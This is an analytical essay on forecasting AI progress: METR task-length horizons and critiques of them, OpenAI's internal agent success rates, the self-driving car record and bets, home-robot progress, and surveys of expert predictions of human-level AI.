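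Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in widely used programs. The benchmark's makers had estimated how long an engineer familiar with the code would need to fix each fault. Horizons on this benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over the same period. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have been too low, particularly for the easier tasks, which would exaggerate the range of task lengths and make progress look faster.

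ErnestScribbler (2026) tested METR's timings more systematically in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November. METR had treated the length of each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler let the lengths vary to reflect the small number of attempts, the people who failed and the tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were much less certain. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be 12 or 62. That would shift the forecast dates by four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one.

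Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because successful attempts alone understate the difficulty of a task that many people fail. This partly offsets Witkin's complaint that the timings are too long.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the long tasks are longer than their timings indicate, and horizons have grown faster than METR reported. This bias would work in the opposite direction to the one Witkin describes, and nobody has measured either bias.

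The result is good evidence that the doubling time does not depend much on imprecise timings. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the choice of tasks, which matters more. When METR revised its collection of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the tasks were the same. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, and an estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent.

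### Tasks that need judgment

METR's standard tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic score. They involve no colleagues or competitors, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. Kwa and colleagues rated how messy the tasks were on 16 features, such as whether conditions change while the agent is working, and found that models did worse on the messier ones. Witkin points out that no model succeeded at more than 30 percent of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the headline result. But scores on the messier half rose about as fast as scores on the rest, with no sign of levelling off.

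Later tests moved further from tasks that a program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. On programming and optimization tasks, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they had tested.

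Models are improving at the judgment tasks too. METR rated the best models' test designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and rated those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". These grades can't be converted into a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Anyone extrapolating from 27 hours therefore has to assume that models' judgment will improve as fast as their programming.

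METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used existing benchmarks to estimate horizons in other fields, such as operating a computer through its screen, though the data was often less reliable. Horizons grew exponentially in these fields too, but their lengths differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so some may still be minutes when others are weeks.

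### Research tasks inside OpenAI

A more direct test is to look at what happens when people hand over real work. In November 2026 OpenAI published success rates for tasks that its researchers had given to agents, counting only those that an agent finished without help. The Rundown AI gives the figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
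| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In seven months, the agents' success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. Some of the gain may have come from the researchers, who chose what to delegate and may have learned which tasks suited the agents. The mix of tasks changed over the period, and OpenAI's figures do not separate the effect of task choice from improvement in the agents.

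The agents still failed at more than half of these tasks, though the best public model had a horizon of 27 hours on METR's tasks. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had announced an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two results can both be true because a system can complete some three-day tasks while failing most half-day tasks.

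Agents' success depended on the kind of work as well as its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful, because trying it takes a researcher little effort. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team for three months' access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, and people at OpenAI also complained about the agents' research judgment.

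### Horizons on real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues from data of this kind that the usual forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. He compared the 80 percent horizons implied by OpenAI's and Google's internal data with those predicted by converting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR horizon. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as those implied by the internal data at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, were more than 110 times too long. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

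Naam's largest ratios compare the companies' data with an extrapolated record of 26.7 hours for September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes on real work. But METR's own figure of 27 hours, reported in November, is for 50 percent success. A fifth of that is 5.4 hours, or 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The gap between METR's tasks and real work is therefore large, but most of the increase in the ratio from 33 to 133 comes from extrapolation.

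OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR's curve has two unknowns, *h* and *β*, so two success rates are enough to find both. If the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the results are:

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

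The 80 percent figures are less reliable, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data. But they are close to Naam's 12 minutes, and they may explain why he found so little growth. Between March and October the agents became much better at long tasks, but the curve also became flatter, so the agents still failed at many short tasks. Progress was almost as fast as METR's when measured at 50 percent success, but there was very little at 80 percent.

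Naam records three objections to his argument. One is that the Epoch index may predict horizons poorly, which would weaken his comparison with the forecasts but not affect the low success rates. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he used. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable figures.

The third objection, that some tasks may be impossible, is potentially the most damaging to his figures for 80 percent success. METR removes faulty tasks from its collection, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that nobody could do, or leave out information it needs. If more than a fifth of requests at every length were like that, even an agent that completed every possible task would succeed less than 80 percent of the time, so it would have no 80 percent horizon. If a tenth were, an agent would have to complete 89 percent of the possible tasks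 to reach 80 percent overall. The effect on the 50 percent horizon is much smaller, because the agent would need to complete only 56 percent of the possible tasks.

At 50 percent success, METR's figure of 27 hours is about twelve times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as engineers who knew the code, which would roughly explain the gap if OpenAI counts the time its own researchers would need. In that case, the two sets of figures imply roughly the same model capabilities and differ mainly because they are based on different people's time.

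The choice still matters a great deal for a forecast. If task length starts at 2.2 hours and doubles every five months, it reaches a year in about four years, in late 2030, whereas METR's figures give 22 months. For 80 percent success, the same calculation gives twenty years. A trend based on two months of one company's data cannot support a date that far away, but it shows how much the short forecast depends on accepting failure half the time.

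## Driving and housework

In November 2010 the journalist Timothy Lee and the economics writer Ryan Avent argued on Twitter about self-driving cars. Avent thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, because the cars would be ready before she turned 16 in 2026. Lee doubted that consumers would have them before the 2030s. They bet $500, on terms that Lee (2010) set out in *A Bet*. For Avent to win, a person with no driver's licence had to be able to get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there three or four hours later. The trip had to be legal and the car commercially available, and nobody could help guide it, from inside or "over the air".

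The bet came due in March 2026. No company offered the trip, and Lee won.

### The reasons on each side

The optimists could cite Google's announcement, a month before the bet, that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles, mostly on public roads. Readers who took Avent's side expected cars to take over the rest of driving in small steps, such as lane keeping and automatic braking, until the driver had nothing left to do. One reader thought Congress would approve self-driving cars before the engineers felt ready, because carmakers would want to sell everybody a new car.

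Lee answered that a person sat behind the wheel of each Google car and took over when it came near a cyclist or anything else tricky. He considered driving on typical roads in normal conditions "practically a solved problem", but thought unusual situations were still difficult. A commercial car would also need backup systems, because it couldn't count on a driver to notice a broken sensor. After a crash, the manufacturer would face a jury and a much larger bill than an ordinary driver does. Regulators would fear being blamed for approving a car that later killed someone. Lee thought 16 years might be enough for the engineering or for the law, but not for both, since legislators would not start in earnest until the cars had a good safety record.

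The points about liability and regulation, which Reihan Salam, writing in National Review, found particularly strong, mattered less than the engineering. When Lee and Avent revisited the bet on Lee and Ball's podcast *AI Summer*, Lee judged that he had been right for the wrong reasons, because rare situations and the practical work of running a fleet had held the cars back more than regulators had. The policy analyst Caleb Watney had also expected "a lot more pushback" from officials, according to R Street Institute's *Regulators are eager for driverless cars—and I might lose a bet*. The bet's route is a partial exception, because the District of Columbia had not yet approved driverless taxis in early 2026.

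Lee's broader forecast was too pessimistic. In 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, began selling the public rides in Phoenix in cars with no one in the front seats, a decade before he expected anything similar. Its cars receive remote help, so a strict judge could have disqualified them even if they had served the route.

### From desert races to promises for 2020

Early progress was fast. DARPA, the US military's research agency, repeated its desert race in 2005, a year after every vehicle had failed within eight miles, and five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Two years later, six finished a 60-mile course through a mock town, sharing the roads with each other and with human drivers. Google hired several of the leading engineers and started its self-driving car project in 2009.

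Anyone who extended that trend would have expected driverless cars within a few years, and the industry did. Ford, Toyota, Volvo, Tesla and Google forecast that self-steering cars would be widely available by 2020 and fully autonomous ones less than five years later, according to Reason's *Will Politicians Block Our Driverless Future?*. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, hoped that his son would not need a driving licence. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. The investor Kai-Fu Lee and the roboticist Rodney Brooks both said they would eat the cars if that happened, and it did not.

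Most of the companies gave up. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in 2022, and Apple cancelled its car project in 2024. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have a permit to test in the state with a driver, down from a high of 58.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, got further than most self-driving car companies but had the worst outcome. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and applied its usual rule of clearing the lane, so the car pulled over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company later admitted filing a false report about the crash. General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December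 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018, when the promises for 2020 had not yet come due. He has scored his predictions every year since. Most are that something will not happen before a given year. The dates below come from Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in the summer of 2026.

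| Prediction | Not before | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis over wide areas of 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo served five in 2025 and 15 by September 2026 |
| The same in 50 of the 100 largest cities | 2028 | Not yet |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in a limited area | 2032 | Waymo comes close to this already |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | None, according to Brooks |
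| Robot that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
| Robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | 2028 | No plausible demonstration |

Brooks's predictions held up far better than the carmakers', but a prediction of this form can fail only if the technology arrives before the date given. He now thinks help for the elderly is "much, much further away" than 2028, and still counts the prediction as correct. His list is good evidence that the industry was too optimistic, but it is little help in estimating when anything will arrive.

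His scoring also depends on what counts as driverless. He leaves the 2032 prediction open because people assist Waymo's cars remotely. On an ordinary reading, it failed in 2024, when Waymo let anyone in San Francisco order a ride from almost any address in its area. He relaxed the rule for the 50-city prediction and scored it early in his own favour, arguing that Waymo could not go from ten cities to fifty in 2027. Waymo had 15 by September, so it would need to slightly more than triple that number. That is still unlikely in a year, but the higher starting count weakens his argument.

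### Waymo and its rivals in late 2026

In October 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 cars and gave more than half a million paid rides a week (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Its American rivals are far behind. Amazon's Zoox serves small areas, and Brooks wrote in the summer that Tesla's taxis all had a person in a front seat or in a car following them. In China, Baidu was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week by late October 2025.

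Waymo's growth has been a poor basis for extrapolation. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* calculated that at this rate weekly rides would probably reach a million by early 2026. The next doubling, to 500,000, took about 18 months, until October 2026. At the old rate, Waymo would have reached about three million by then, six times as many.

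Waymo's driverless cars have a strong safety record. Waymo's own data cover 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Over that distance, the cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95 percent, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. The count could easily have been 1 or 9 by chance, but even 9 would be a reduction of about 85 percent. The comparison holds only for the places where the cars drive. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that these are urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

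Self-driving cars have done badly on freeways. In 2010 a reader of Lee's post thought freeways were "much easier to handle" than streets, which is understandable because they have no pedestrians, crossings or oncoming traffic. Waymo first took passengers on freeways in November 2025 (James 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). It stopped in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. It started again at the end of July (Holt 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

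On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that Waymo also suspended freeway rides outside California, though it kept testing with specialists at the wheel. The cars were still off the freeways at the end of the month, and Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reported that experts were puzzled that freeways, supposedly the easiest roads, seemed to be the hardest for the cars.

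Speed is probably part of the answer. A driverless car that can't handle a situation on a street can stop and wait for help, but on a freeway stopping is itself dangerous. Braking from 65 miles an hour also takes almost seven times the distance it takes from 25.

The cars need help fairly often. Brooks describes staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers left open. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or once every 206 miles. At that rate, an American who drives 13,500 miles a year would need help more than once a week.

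### What each nine of reliability demands

Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022. In his 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled that an early Waymo car gave him a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014. But one perfect drive is weak evidence of reliability, and the service took years longer to arrive.

This table is for a hypothetical car with the same small chance of a serious mistake on every mile. Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99 percent is two nines and 99.9 percent is three. The last column uses 33.3 million miles, the distance Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026.

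| Miles without a serious mistake | Chance of a perfect 10-mile demonstration | Mistakes in 33.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 3.3 million |
| 99% | 90% | 333,000 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 33,300 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 3,330 |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 333 |
| 99.9999% | 99.999% | 33 |
| 99.99999% | 99.9999% | 3 |

A car with two nines of reliability (99%) will usually impress a passenger, and from three nines on, a passenger can hardly tell one car from another on a short ride. Across a fleet, though, each additional nine cuts the number of failures by a factor of ten.

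Human drivers set a high standard. By Waymo's figures, they would have had 58 serious-injury crashes in 271 million miles, or one every 4.7 million miles or so. That is between six and seven nines of reliability per mile. A car that makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles would have to improve 47,000-fold to match them.

Karpathy thinks "every single nine is the same amount of work", and guessed that Tesla gained two or three in his five years there. At that pace, the 4.7 nines between a good demonstration and an average human driver would take eight to twelve years. A car that was ready to demonstrate in 2014 would then match the average driver between 2022 and 2026. This applies a guess about Tesla to Waymo, but it fits Waymo's history better than the carmakers' promises did.

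Each additional nine of reliability also takes more driving to demonstrate. If a car has one serious crash every *N* miles, its chance of driving 3*N* miles without one is about 5 percent. A company that wants to be 95 percent sure of doing better than one crash in 4.7 million miles therefore needs about 14 million miles without a crash. A single car driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would take 54 years to cover that distance. Deaths occur about 1.2 times per 100 million miles on American roads, so the same test for deaths requires 250 million miles without one. Waymo has only just driven that far, so its record is much weaker evidence about fatal crashes than about injuries.

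The mistakes that remain are also the strangest. Cruise's engineers had presumably never recorded a case in which another car threw a pedestrian under one of theirs. As mistakes become rarer, engineers have fewer examples to learn from. A large fleet produces thousands every quarter at one mistake per thousand miles, but only three at one per ten million.

Waymo's cars are better at avoiding crashes than at driving without help. They went 206 miles between requests for help, about 166,000 miles between collisions of any kind, and about 90 million miles between serious-injury crashes. When the software is unsure, the car can often slow down or stop, which causes a delay instead of a dangerous mistake. This works well for passengers, but the 206-mile figure is a better measure of what the cars can do by themselves. The rate of requests per mile did not improve between the second and third quarters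 of 2026.

Liability pushes the standard even higher. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash that involved its driver-assistance system, although the jury put most of the blame on the driver. Lee described this risk in 2010. A company that faces such verdicts has good reason to wait until its cars are much safer than human drivers.

Programmers can tolerate far more failure, because they can throw a failed attempt away and run another. Nobody can do that with a collision.

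The programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood have a bet that is stricter than Lee's and is still running. Under the terms Atwood gave in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Carmack wins if, by 1 January 2030, people in major cities can buy cars, or rides in cars, that handle all driving under all conditions. A service that avoids freeways would not be enough.

### Folding towels, and Moravec's paradox

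In 2010 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, taught a two-armed robot called the PR2 to fold towels it had never seen before. The robot picked up a towel from a pile and turned it in front of its cameras until it found two corners. It then gripped the corners, pulled the towel straight and folded it on a table. It succeeded with all 50 towels in the test, taking about 25 minutes for each. The researchers' video of the robot, sped up 50 times, became popular.

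A year later Watson beat the best human players at *Jeopardy!*. Moravec had described this contrast in 1988, when he observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to do well on intelligence tests and board games, but that they could not match a one-year-old at perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He explained that evolution has been refining sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless even though they are extremely elaborate. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people are not especially good at it.

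The Computer History Museum makes the same point by comparing cars with cockroaches. A cockroach the size of a car would run and dodge at over 200 miles an hour, and engineers needed 50 years to give cars a fraction of that skill. Vehicles steered themselves sooner at sea, in the air and on Mars, where there are fewer fragile things to hit.

The paradox is a pattern in examples that people happened to notice, and it has exceptions. Recognising a dog was a standard example until 2012, and understanding a joke was another. Machines learned to do both once researchers had enough pictures and text to train them on. This suggests a second explanation, that machines improve fastest at skills of which people have already left a huge record. It fits recent progress better than evolution alone does. Nobody has a comparable record of what people's hands feel and do while folding a towel.

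### Home robots on measured tests

In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a robot on T-shirts and shorts. By the company's own count, the robot folded and stacked the garment within 200 seconds in more than 90 percent of attempts. Going from 25 minutes for a towel to 200 seconds for a T-shirt, which is harder to fold, is a 7.5-fold increase in speed over fifteen years, or one doubling about every five years.

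Whole jobs are harder. In late 2025, Stanford researchers held the BEHAVIOR challenge, a contest with 50 simulated household jobs, such as picking up rubbish and putting away Halloween decorations. The organisers supplied 1,200 hours of demonstrations by human operators. The winning program scored 26 percent, with partial credit for unfinished jobs. Newer programs have probably done better, but simulated housework is also easier than real housework because nothing breaks.

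Brooks is scathing about company videos, which he calls "humanoid theater". The homes in them are film sets, with wide clear paths and no people. By his account, nobody has shown a robot that can cope with the steps, clutter and narrow gaps of ordinary American homes, even in a laboratory. He has a commercial interest, as the founder of a company that sells a different kind of robot, but he also knows the problem well. iRobot, which he co-founded, has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes. They sell partly because a failure, such as getting stuck under the sofa, does no harm.

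Mistakes matter more in most chores. Suppose a robot puts 40 things into the dishwasher each evening and handles each correctly 99 percent of the time. It would finish the load without a mistake on 67 percent of evenings, and would drop or misplace something about 146 times a year. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it would still make about 15 mistakes a year.

Better software might not be enough, because the robots' bodies are also a problem. In October 2025 Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried Neo, a $20,000 home robot from the company 1X. A person in a virtual-reality headset was controlling it, and it still took five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. Since a human was supplying the intelligence, the robot was presumably slowed down by its hands, its senses and the link to its operator. In 2008, however, a Stanford robot under human control tidied a living room and unloaded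 a dishwasher, and many roboticists concluded that only the software was missing. The two results are compatible if present robot bodies can do the work but are too clumsy to do it at a useful speed.

### From software to physical work

RethinkX's *How autonomous vehicles will trigger the age of robots* argues that driving is fundamentally similar to other physical labour, so the technology should carry over from cars to other physical work. The underlying methods do carry over, but driving was an unusually favourable case. Every human driver already demonstrates the task in a machine that engineers can fit with sensors, and roads have rules and markings. A car also has to avoid contact with things, whereas a household robot has to touch nearly everything it works on.

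The measured rates of improvement also differ. METR compared fields in 2025 and found that the horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance system doubled about every 20 months, much more slowly than that of the language models. A forecaster who applied the software doubling time of 3.6 months to driving would expect more than five doublings in the time Tesla's system took for one.

The slow progress of 2010 to 2020 is a poor guide to the next ten years of robotics, because the methods have changed. Berkeley's engineers wrote a program specifically for towels, while newer robots use networks much like the language models of 2026. These networks take in camera images and an instruction, and put out movements instead of words. One network can attempt many chores, including some with objects that its developers never showed it. The same shift from many special methods to one general method transformed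 language and vision, and fast progress followed in those fields.

It does less for reliability. An AI system can rewrite a robot's software overnight, but somebody then has to test it on real dishes, in real time. Developers can speed this up somewhat by running a thousand robots at once or by training them in simulation, which works better for walking than for handling wet cloth. Waymo's history suggests that progress can speed up after the slow part, since the company took about five years to expand from one metropolitan area to five and less than another year to reach 15.

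Whether any of this delays human-level machine intelligence depends partly on the definition. Google DeepMind's standard for "exceptional AGI" leaves out physical tasks, so a machine could meet it without being able to load a dishwasher. But forecasts of what machines will do in the world also depend on how fast the machines can be built. A company can copy a new language model to millions of users in a day, while replacing the country's cars would take many years. Americans own about 290 million motor vehicles and buy about 16 million new ones a year, so replacing them all would take about 18 years even if every new one were driverless from tomorrow.

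## Dates for human-level AI, predicted around 2011 and since

On 16 January 2011, a month before Watson's *Jeopardy!* match, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute handed out a questionnaire at a conference on machine intelligence. The questionnaire defined a human-level machine as one that could take over almost any mental work from people, even work that calls for social skills, common sense or creativity in science. Participants estimated the years by which there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that such machines existed, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress.

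*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies, from about 41 percent of the conference participants. The median dates for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Nobody expected a 50 percent chance before 2030, and two people thought such machines impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with "a large grain of salt" because the sample was small and self-selected.

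### Estimates from 2012 and 2013, and Shane Legg's

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) put a similar question to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 answered. They set a lower bar, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. For even odds, the median was 2040 among the 72 respondents from two conferences on artificial general intelligence, and 2050 among the 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers.

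The choice of respondents could matter far more than that. Müller and Bostrom also report a vote at a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. Of 123 people, 41 percent thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said machines would never do it.

Respondents in 2012 and 2013 also picked the kinds of research they thought most likely to contribute to human-level AI. Cognitive science came first with 48 percent, while 40 percent chose neural networks, which had just won the ImageNet contest. Even if their dates prove accurate, many respondents expected human-level AI to come from research other than neural networks.

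Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, gave the best-known early date. In a 2011 interview he answered the Oxford question with 2018, 2028 and 2050. He later told TIME that he had first made the prediction more than two decades earlier. At the end of 2009 he reviewed his predictions in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, which starts from a graph of the speed of the fastest computers over 50 years, so he based the date at least partly on hardware, as Moravec and Kurzweil had.

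In December 2011 Legg described his forecast for human-level AI as a log-normal curve, a distribution with a long tail of late dates, that peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028. The median of such a curve lies about two-thirds of the way from the peak to the mean, so he was giving roughly even odds of human-level AI by 2027.

### Twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Many of the predicted dates were fifty years or more apart, but there was a cluster at 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That range included 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34 percent) and 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert (39 percent). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

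A date about twenty years away is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to make their work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will check it during the current stage of their careers. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives because they hope it will save them from death. They rejected the theory because only 22 percent of the predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

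Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, so Kurzweil, Moravec and Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

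Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' fields. Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) placed 54 percent of their dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 percent for futurists and 27 percent for other AI researchers. In AI Impacts' cleaned version of the data, the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date in predictions made since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Public statements also gave dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. Part of the difference between groups comes from who enters a field and who chooses to speak in public.

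None of this shows that experts are good at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala had a reason for doubt that the spreadsheet error doesn't affect. People develop reliable judgement when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody has had that feedback about human-level AI. They also thought forecasters were much better at estimating how long hard work would take than when someone would have a new idea, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date.

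The cluster of predictions at 16 to 25 years is hard to interpret. In 2012, that range meant 2028 to 2037. If human-level machines arrive then, the prediction will have been right, but forecasters in earlier decades made the same prediction just as confidently and were wrong.

### Surveys of researchers since 2016

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It asks when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The table gives the years by which respondents saw an even chance. The 2016 and 2022 figures come from *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), and the last figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which used 2,778 replies. The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports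 the replies of 296 researchers to a question with a lower bar, more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks.

| Survey | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The predicted date hardly changed for six years, then changed by more than a decade in the next year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys.

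Researchers' expectations shifted slightly before 2022, even though their predicted date barely moved. If in 2016 they had thought human-level AI had the same chance of arriving in each year that began without it, with even odds after 45 years, then six years later, still without it, they should have put even odds another 45 years away, in 2067. They said 2059, so on that assumption they had found the progress of those years mildly encouraging.

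Zhang and colleagues also went back to people who had answered in 2016, and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. This group's date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. Between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, the date at which researchers expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. Researchers apparently judged this date separately from the date of human-level AI, because if they had worked out the latter from the steps towards it, a change of 25 years in one step should have moved it too.

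In the fourth survey, of 1,580 researchers in 2024, the predicted dates moved earlier again. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the researchers' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Every task or every job

In the 2023 survey, the predicted date was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, a gap of 69 years. The gap had been about a century the year before, when the predicted date for every occupation was 2164.

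The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asked about particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, and had people name a job likely to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking of "tasks" in general. The predicted date for occupations also changed by 48 years in a single year, which suggests that few respondents held a firm view of it.

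The way a question is asked affects the forecast even when the definition stays the same. Zhang and colleagues asked some people for the year in which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50 percent, and others for the chance that it would arrive within a fixed number of years. The first group's times to human-level AI were 57 percent shorter. At that ratio, a researcher whose answers to the second question implied 50 years would have said about 21 years in response to the first. The 2023 survey averages both forms, so its date of 2047 falls between the dates the two would give separately.

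### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

Recent predictions range from next year to the middle of the century. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus have fallen from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even on a question that requires some robotics. In October 2025, Karpathy guessed that it would take another decade, which is later than is typical at the companies he has worked for.

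The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg still gives even odds by 2028, but for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects a machine capable of the full range of human thought, including new scientific theories, three to six years later. In 2011 he said "human level" was a vague term, but if he meant the full range, his date has moved from 2028 to between 2031 and 2034.

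The most careful definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answer new questions every month. In the spring of 2026, its organisers described a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of a person. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

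Those dates leave out the 20 percent chance that human-level AI doesn't arrive this century. With that included, the experts' chance is 40 percent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60 percent by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so it passes one half in about 2057.

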